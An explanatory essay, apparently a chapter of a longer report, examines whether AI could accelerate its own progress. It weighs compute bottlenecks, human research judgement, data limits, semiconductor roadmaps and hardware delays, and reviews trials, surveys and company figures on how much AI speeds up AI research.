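Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the fullest reply. It starts from the σ of 0.7 that one study found for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI had used to argue that a software-only loop would fizzle out. With equal weights, this value would cap software progress at about six times its present pace, even with an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers. Forethought considers a cap below ten times implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers.

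One reason is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, using the same chips. Better software then doubles both inputs to the CES formula, which doubles research output whatever the value of σ, so the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

This works only if experiments on small models are informative about large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* identifies that assumption as the crux of the dispute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which is evidence against the assumption. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten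 years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. That is good evidence against strict dependence on near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against partial dependence, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute both rose steeply in the same years and could have hidden a slowdown from the lack of such experiments.

AIs doing research could also choose experiments better, by having better ideas, designing sharper tests and stopping failing runs early. The economic studies behind the usual values of σ measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher matched the best in the company, and the median answer was six times. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and it covers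 only the range of human ability.

Substitution also gets easier with time. When labour suddenly becomes plentiful, companies at first lack the equipment to use it, but later they find methods that need less equipment. Long-run growth data are more consistent with a σ near 1 than short-run studies are. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks, though some of the adjustment requires experiments to find out which new methods work.

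The last reply is that no one has tested the CES function over the range a software explosion would cover. Studies of σ usually draw on data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while a software explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The ceilings in the first table are therefore extrapolations too, and less well tested than most fitted trends.

Forethought settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1 and concludes that compute would not become a bottleneck until late in an explosion. In the figures above, though, σ already makes a large difference with a thousand times the labour. Research output is 32 times its starting level at σ = 1 but only about 10 times at σ = 0.83. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000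 within a year.

Progress would continue under a compute bottleneck because compute is growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. With chip price-performance improving 49 per cent a year, the 2025 budget would buy about 2.7 times as much compute as the 2024 budget. If σ is below 1 and AI labour becomes abundant, research effort rises once to the ceiling set by compute, then grows only as fast as compute. The trend line shifts upwards and keeps roughly its old slope. With r = 1 and efficiency tripling each year, the eventual lead over the old line would be about eight months at σ = 0.5, a year and a half at σ = 0.7 and three years at σ = 0.83.

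### Tasks that only people can do

Human judgement could limit the loop in the same way. Researchers often speak of "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing. If AI writes all the code but people still choose the direction, their choices become the limiting factor.

This bottleneck can shrink if AI takes over more tasks as it improves, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which treats research tasks as complements. Consider a simplified version in which AI's work and experiments are free. If people do a share h of the tasks, all the researchers can concentrate on those, and research output is (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) times what the same people would produce without AI, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

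| Tasks only people can do | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 1% | 720-fold | 10,000-fold |

Automating the first half of the tasks achieves little compared with automating most of the rest, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the whole economy. With a fixed number of people, progress accelerates only if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1, it must take over at least 29 per cent of them each time the technology doubles. If AI never takes over some small set of judgements, acceleration eventually stops, possibly at a level far above today's.

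Evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Favaro and Clark in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic was judging its own model, however, and picking the best of several next steps is easier than setting a research programme. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. In 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had AI attempt research on its own and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. The Anthropic figures suggest that the human share is shrinking, but they cover too few models to show how fast it shrinks per doubling of efficiency, which the model requires as an input.

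### Data

A shortage of data may also slow algorithmic progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data, from cleaner text for pretraining to the tasks and feedback that companies buy for the later stages of training. If he is right, part of the past trend came from an input that researchers cannot produce just by thinking harder. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering pretraining text gives only a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about the later stages, where AI could help design new *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score.

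The 2024 study of algorithmic progress led by Anson Ho suggests the opposite. It argues that most algorithmic improvements also get more out of each piece of data, so data need not become the limit. Nobody has good figures on how much laboratories spend on data, so the two positions are hard to compare.

A shortage of data could also keep some capabilities from accelerating while others do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Algorithm work is easy to score automatically, so an AI can practise it without much outside data, whereas diagnosing patients or running a business produces slower and messier feedback. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capabilities stayed on their old trend. Programming benchmarks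 would then show a break in the trend that measures of economic output would not.

### An experiment that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They mainly propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group innovates. Random assignment avoids the main problem with the laboratory data, which is that companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time and for the same reasons. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and varying algorithms and data separately to find out how much each contributes.

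Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomise labour and compute across teams. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. It would be even cheaper to survey managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The size of the change matters as much as the randomisation. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 at σ = 0.5, by 1.41 at σ = 1 and by 1.46 at σ = 2. A manager could not tell these values apart by guessing, and it would be hard to do so even with a trial of a few dozen teams. Multiplying labour by ten gives 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3, which are much easier to tell apart. A company can make a change that large by giving randomly chosen teams ten times as many AI agents, which it could not do with human researchers.

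Such a trial would leave some of the dispute open. A trial lasting a few months would measure short-run substitution, whereas Forethought's case rests partly on what happens after researchers reorganise their work. Ho and Whitfill add that testing whether an algorithm works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a handful of companies can afford. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trial among the data they wished AI companies would produce.

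## Could AI speed up an industry that moves to a shared timetable?

AI research gets its computing power from an industry in which many companies have to be ready at the same time. A chipmaker can't use a lithography machine that prints finer patterns until other firms supply the masks, light-sensitive chemicals and measuring tools to match. For decades these firms used Moore's law to decide when to have their products ready. If the industry partly chose its own pace, better research tools might not change that pace.

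### How the industry agreed on dates

Chipmakers plan by *technology node*, a generation of manufacturing processes originally named for the size of the features it could print. In 1992 the American industry's trade association set up a committee to write a fifteen-year national roadmap. According to *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997), such a roadmap contains common performance targets, the alternative technologies and milestones for reaching them, and a common path for research.

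The roadmap scheduled feature sizes of 0.5 micrometres for 1992, 0.35 for 1995, 0.25 for 1998, 0.18 for 2001 and 0.12 for 2004 (Spencer and Seidel, 2004, *International Technology Roadmaps*). Each step shrinks features by about 30 per cent, which halves the area a circuit needs (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.49), so density would double every three years. Companies that made lithography lenses, or the chemicals used with the machines, could see from these dates when customers would want the next machine.

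The research consortium SEMATECH, which the Defense Department half funded at first, led much of this work. The economist Kenneth Flamm, who helped to shape the policy as a government official, writes in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009) that SEMATECH set a new goal in 1992 of cutting the time between nodes from three years to two. Companies identified the likely "showstoppers" together and put extra research into them. An American law of the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust suits, so competitors could discuss their schedules openly.

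The industry reached the 0.25-micrometre node a year early, and the 1997 roadmap made two years the standard interval between nodes. By 2001 the industry was producing at 0.13 micrometres, roughly three years ahead of the original schedule.

The roadmap became international in 1998, when organisations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined. It ended in 2016, and its successor, run under the engineering society IEEE, covers whole systems as well as chips. By the end of the 2010s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing to make the most advanced processors, so fewer companies needed a common plan. New nodes still arrived about every two years, with "7 nanometres" in 2018, "5" in 2020 and "3" in 2022, followed by "2" in 2025. These names no longer match any measured size, so they show when each new process arrived but not how much it improved.

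### Did the target set the pace?

Many historians and sociologists think Moore's law came true partly because people believed it. Disco and van der Meulen, who edited a 1998 book on how new technologies take shape, wrote that technical procedures alone can't explain why the law held so well. Companies, scientists and governments judged their own and each other's work by the law's predictions and aimed to meet them. In the same book, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described expectations as "prospective structures" that people fill in by acting on them.

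In *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (1996), Schaller reported that people increasingly called Moore's law a "controlling variable" or a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came to agree, saying that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in Van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

The historian Cyrus Mody describes the main disagreement in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the leading institutions "legislated" because they needed a common target. The writer Kevin Kelly believes the pace is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up. Mody mostly sides with Brock and borrows a phrase from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who called economics "an engine, not a camera" because economists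 help to create the markets they describe.

According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), Intel could stay on Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and helped establish the roadmaps. The target was useful to everyone, but most useful to the company that was best at meeting it.

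There are two main alternatives to this self-fulfilling explanation. One is physical scaling, since a smaller transistor is usually cheaper and faster, and each shrink makes the next one worth attempting. The other is demand, which paid for the research. *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (2017) calls the self-fulfilling explanation "too weak" because exponential growth lasted more than fifty years and also appeared in whole computer systems and markets. The steady cost declines that Farmer and Lafond found in dozens of other technologies are further evidence against it, since most of those industries had no roadmap.

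The accounts make different predictions about when the pace should change, and the history contains several useful cases.

The trend began before anyone treated it as a target. In an interview for Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), Moore doubted that anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. The slowdown he had forecast for the end of the decade came almost immediately, because a promising new kind of memory turned out to be sensitive to natural radiation. A shared expectation cannot explain either the early pace or this slowdown.

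Competition then held the industry to a schedule. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, mostly before the roadmap existed, memory chips doubled in density about every 26 months. Before Japanese firms entered the market, a few American companies running late could delay a whole generation of chips. In the early 1980s, Japanese firms released 64K memory chips almost two years before most American firms, which were late because they had tried to use the 64K generation to prepare techniques for the next one. By the time the American chips arrived, Japanese firms controlled the market.

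The change of the mid-1990s is the best evidence that coordination matters, since SEMATECH set out to shorten the cycle and the cycle shortened. But Flamm notes that competition was also intensifying worldwide, which would have encouraged faster releases anyway. Later roadmaps also kept forecasting a return to three-year intervals, partly because some companies wanted a slower and more profitable cycle. The slowdown didn't come for years, which suggests that publishing a timetable isn't enough to make the industry follow it.

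Physical limits also overrode expectations. In 2003 and 2004, microprocessors ran into what Flamm calls a "brick wall" of power use and heat, and clock speeds stopped rising as they had before, even though engineers had good reason to want the increases to continue.

Some of the regularity that all these accounts try to explain isn't real. Mollick points out that Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because Moore could find none close to the technical limit. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in two popular articles without that explanation, which made the growth look steadier than it was.

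On this evidence, scaling made progress possible, competition and demand made it hard to slow down, and the roadmap mainly helped suppliers to be ready at the same time. The roadmap probably also sped up progress once, by shortening the cycle. This speedup is the least certain of these effects, because there is no comparable industry without a roadmap.

### Why better research need not bring earlier nodes

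If a node needs many new products, the slowest supplier determines its date. Suppose it needs ten, and each takes 24 months to develop. If AI lets nine suppliers finish in 12 months, the node still arrives after 24. Those nine must wait a year to start earning back what they spent, so next time they will probably use AI to do the same work more cheaply instead of sooner.

This matters even if the return to research in chips is as high as 5, the figure that Bloom and colleagues' data imply. That estimate measures how much progress research effort produces, not how much effort companies will choose to make. Suppose the industry aims only to stay on its old trend, which takes a doubling of research effort every ten years. An AI tool that doubled each researcher's output would let companies meet the same dates for the next ten years without adding researchers. Density would stay on its old trend,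 and companies would spend less on research.

Chipmakers have stronger reasons to hurry than their suppliers do. Flamm explains that a company that slows down gains nothing if its rivals slow down too, and may lose a lot if they don't. Arriving first can also win customers for a whole generation of chips, as it did for the Japanese memory makers. So the pace is easier to raise than to lower, although no chipmaker can raise it without its suppliers.

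AI also differs from most research breakthroughs because it could help all ten suppliers at about the same time. If all ten could finish in 12 months, they would only need to agree on a new date.

### Resetting the timetable

SEMATECH adopted the two-year goal in 1992, and Flamm dates the industry's move to a two-year cycle to 1995, which gives a rough idea of how long such an agreement takes to have an effect. The shorter cycle raised the growth rate of density, but the rate did not keep rising. If each node doubles density, going from three years to two raises the continuously compounded growth rate from 23 to 35 per cent a year.

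The effect on prices was smaller than this suggests. Flamm estimates that about half of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices came from cheaper manufacturing and the rest from better designs and other causes, including possible changes in profit margins. The shorter cycle accounted for a sixth to a third of the part due to manufacturing, or about 8 to 17 per cent of the total fall.

Yet the rate at which prices fell changed considerably. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999, which shortened the time they took to halve from 16 months to under 9. The decline slowed sharply between 2003 and 2005. A forecaster who extended the late-1990s trend would have greatly overestimated the price decline over the next decade, and one who assumed continued acceleration would have overestimated it by even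 more.

More recently, Nvidia also chose a faster schedule. It used to release a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years, but in 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had moved to yearly releases. It could do this without new process nodes arriving any faster. Its Blackwell chips used an improved version of the same TSMC process as the previous generation, and gained much of their speed by joining two large pieces of silicon in one package.

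Yearly chip releases steepen Epoch AI's price-performance trend only if each chip is more than 1.49 times as good as the last. The trend already implies that much improvement a year, or 2.2 times every two years. When several releases use the same manufacturing process, the extra gains have to come from design, packaging and memory. In 1975, Moore saw a similar source of progress run low.

### Delays that research can't remove quickly

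Even if every company agreed to hurry, some steps would still take a fixed amount of time. These steps affect the software, chip technology and chip production loops very differently.

TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there about four and a half years later, at the end of 2024. Its first factory in Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took under three years from the start of construction. At those speeds, a factory that a company decides to build in late 2026 would reach volume production between 2029 and 2031. AI could speed up planning and equipment installation, but people would still have to pour the concrete and connect the machines.

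**Lithography machines.** ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. It recorded sales of 44 in 2024. In 2022 it set a goal of being able to build 90 a year by 2025 or 2026, which shows how far ahead it has to plan. Research can help sooner by getting more out of machines that factories already own. For example, a chemical that needs less light lets the same machine expose more wafers an hour.

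**Process qualification.** A wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes its chips, typically spends three months or more going through an advanced process. Engineers who must see the result of one trial before planning the next therefore get about four rounds a year, and a new process that needs eight rounds takes about two years. AI that chose trials well enough to halve the number of rounds could save one of those years, but it couldn't shorten each round much. Finished chips also have to pass reliability tests, and a standard one runs them hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

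AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several memory chips on top of each other. Micron, one of its three main makers, has estimated that each bit of it uses as much wafer capacity as about three bits of ordinary memory. Switching production lines to it therefore cuts the supply of ordinary memory. This is a large part of the reason for the memory shortage of 2026, which has affected buyers of ordinary computers as well as AI companies. Adding capacity takes years. Micron broke ground on a factory in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first wafers in 2027.

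Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 typically took about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Data centre owners can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site. More efficient chips also help because they do more computing with the available power. AI can help design these chips without waiting for new grid connections.

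These delays set how often each feedback loop can repeat, which in Burtsev's model limits how fast a lead in capability can grow. The first delay in the table is Burtsev's round figure of half a year, and the others are rough allowances for the steps described above.

| Loop | Assumed delay | Full cycles in two years | Full cycles in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 6 months | 4 | 20 |
| Chip design, through to installed chips | 2 years | 1 | 5 |
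| Chip production, through new factories | 4 years | 0 | 2 |

A better algorithm can run on every chip a company owns within days of its release, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. Even so, new designs soon make up most of the world's AI computing power, because the stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old (1 − 1/3.3).

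AI chip production can also grow for a while without new factories if chipmakers give AI a larger share of the wafers they already make. If AI used a tenth of a factory's output and that share doubled every year, AI would use all of the output in a little over three years. After that, growth would depend on new factories or on getting more computing from each wafer. The memory shortage suggests that memory is already close to this limit.

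Chip production is the feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues think most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest to start, which makes forecasting harder. They give it about an 80 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 50 per cent for software. They reason that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't become too hard to extract. Their estimate covers whether each doubling would be quicker than the last, not how long the first would take.

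### Which parts of the hardware line could bend

Within two years, AI could raise the price-performance of chips through faster design, better packaging and better use of installed equipment. Suppose half of the 49 per cent yearly improvement comes from manufacturing and half from design, as Flamm found for microprocessors in the late 1990s. If AI doubled the pace of design gains and manufacturing kept to its timetable, price-performance would improve by about 82 per cent a year and double every 14 months instead of every 21. If manufacturing supplied three quarters of the improvement, price-performance would improve by about 65 per cent a year. On a logarithmic chart, the trend in both cases would be a steeper straight line, and it would curve upwards only if the pace of design gains kept rising.

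The line could also bend downwards in the same period. Price-performance depends on what buyers pay, so a memory shortage can make computing more expensive even while the chips improve. A power shortage can leave new chips in storage, which would slow the growth of usable computing power without showing up in chip prices.

Within ten years, the industry could shorten the interval between nodes again and build factories that AI helped to design, but chip production probably couldn't feed back on itself more than two or three times. The old manufacturing timetable is therefore less reliable for forecasts that far ahead. The timing of any change would depend on suppliers agreeing to move together, and the industry's earlier attempt took about three years.

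## How much faster does AI make AI research today?

New factories and manufacturing processes take years, but an AI company can use a better model in its own research within days. If AI is already speeding up AI progress, the effect should appear first among the research staff of a few companies. Those companies have begun to publish figures, including that AI writes 80 per cent of the code and that research is moving less than twice as fast. Both can be true, because the share of code AI writes is a different measure from the speed of research.

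### Four measures that are easy to confuse

The *code share* is the fraction of new code that AI writes. *Task uplift* is how much faster a person finishes a piece of work with AI than without it. *Programme uplift* is how much more a whole research group achieves with AI, including the parts of its work that don't use AI. The *rate of progress* is how fast the models improve, which also depends on how much computing power the company adds and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

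A ten-day research project might include three days of writing code, with the rest spent choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If AI writes all the code ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 days. The code share is 100 per cent and the task uplift is 10, but the programme uplift is only 1.37.

This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

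1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |

The law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero). Researchers can do better than it predicts by changing how they work, for instance by trying five quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, describes an example of the law inside the company. Once Claude was producing much more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

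AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does. Suppose AI doubles what every researcher gets done, and researchers account for a third of research effort, with computing power making up the rest. In a Cobb-Douglas model, total effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26 per cent. If the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to effort (λ = 1), algorithmic efficiency that used to triple each year would at first improve 26 per cent faster. But training compute, growing fivefold a year, supplies about 60 per cent of the growth in effective compute, and AI doesn't directly speed up that part. Overall progress would be only about 10 per cent faster, and without further uplift even that gain would fade as ideas got harder to find.

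### What the randomised trials found

The most rigorous evidence is on how much AI speeds up individual tasks, and it is already old. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

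In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results, published in February (METR 2026), point in the opposite direction from the first trial's. The returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include zero.

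METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, which is where AI speeds up work most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

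An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speed-up of 6 per cent for the whole sample, with a range of about 5 to 25 per cent depending on the context. The author chose some values that favoured high speed-ups, to see how much the missing tasks might matter.

The trials therefore suggest that 2025 tools modestly sped up tasks on mature software projects, but they provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026 or about AI research. Such trials become harder to repeat as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it.

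### What people report about themselves

Surveys are easier to run, and they give much larger estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

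AI can increase speed more than value because it changes what people choose to do. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by speed, the week's uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9. But without AI the academic wouldn't have built the website, and it may add almost nothing to the research. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so Claude didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

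To estimate uplift, people also have to imagine the same month without AI, and they misjudge it. In METR's first trial, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could check, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so.

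Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should remove some of the inflation from counting work people take on only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

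The company's estimate for research as a whole is far more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. Amdahl's law can reconcile the two figures. Suppose AI made people's own work 4 times faster and sped up nothing else. Research as a whole would then be less than twice as fast if that work originally took up less than two thirds of the total time.

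Surveys can also err toward low answers when those are convenient. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk.

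The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1 per cent and 45 per cent would have ticked the same box. Employees could see from the title and opening lines that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold. Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic messaged them individually to clarify what they meant. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question.

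METR also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration, since AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field in the months after its release.

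### Where agents succeed and where they fail

Potential programme uplift depends on which parts of research AI can do without help. Agents do best when a computer can score the result. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, so they are useful for comparing models but don't measure real training gains.

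Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

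In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a scoring rule. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for the conference.

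Both rejected it, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their early ideas closely resembled the authors'. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-made datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They spent less than half of their model budget, although their automated reviewers kept telling them the papers weren't good enough. They mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

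This test is small and imperfect. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own answers to the question. A second run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result doesn't depend on one model. Stronger models have appeared since.

Anthropic's data suggest the same weakness. Mythos Preview beat researchers 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately limited that comparison to moments when the researcher was about to make a poor choice. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20 per cent of the time.

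Favaro and Clark argue that this matters less than it seems, because the field rarely depends on brilliant ideas and mostly advances by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing a direction is less than a tenth of the work, as they suggest, Amdahl's law would allow a programme uplift above 10. But AI would have to make everything else take almost no time, including the wait for experiments, and Anthropic's research is far below that uplift today.

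### What the companies count

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

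In September 2026 Anthropic added a measure that covers more than code, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index rates work from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

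The index measures who does the work, not how much time AI saves. Suppose its percentages were shares of working time, and the tasks that Claude leads took people no time. Programme uplift would be 1.35 if collaboration saved no time on the rest, and 2.4 if it halved the time for another 64 per cent of the work. A rapid rise in the index is good evidence that AI is taking over more tasks, but the same figures are consistent with very different speedups.

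OpenAI published mostly measures of use. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that the median had stayed around $150 from June into July before climbing steeply. He guessed that researchers had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model roughly quadrupled use within weeks, though use is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

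The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute spent on internal coding needs similar care. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and the multiple is large in part because the starting share was so small.

OpenAI's most informative figure is that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

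### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available numbers into one rough test. They ask how much a small improvement in AI raises research effort, and compare that with the amount needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is

r × (proportional rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from the relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2) to the index. With r = 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort to keep progress from slowing, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

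For the actual figure, they used Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. If Anthropic's staff are now 4 times as productive, as they reported, the gain is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. That is below the threshold, so on this estimate AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. To reach 15 per cent per point, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points.

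All the inputs are weak, especially the fourfold uplift. It is self-reported, it covers only people's work although research effort also includes experiments, and it refers to Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8. These problems probably make the 9 per cent figure too high. However, the estimate of r may be too low. The most recent figure for algorithmic progress gives an r of 2.1, which lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent per point. The table multiplies the three factors under different assumptions, and a result above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

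| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Per ECI point | Result if r = 1 | Result if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Among the reported numbers, only the highest uplift combined with the highest r passes the test. If Anthropic's research as a whole is less than twice as fast, the feedback falls well short in both columns. The figure of 6.5 could also be wrong. It assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as extra compute does, but Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic gains depend on scale.

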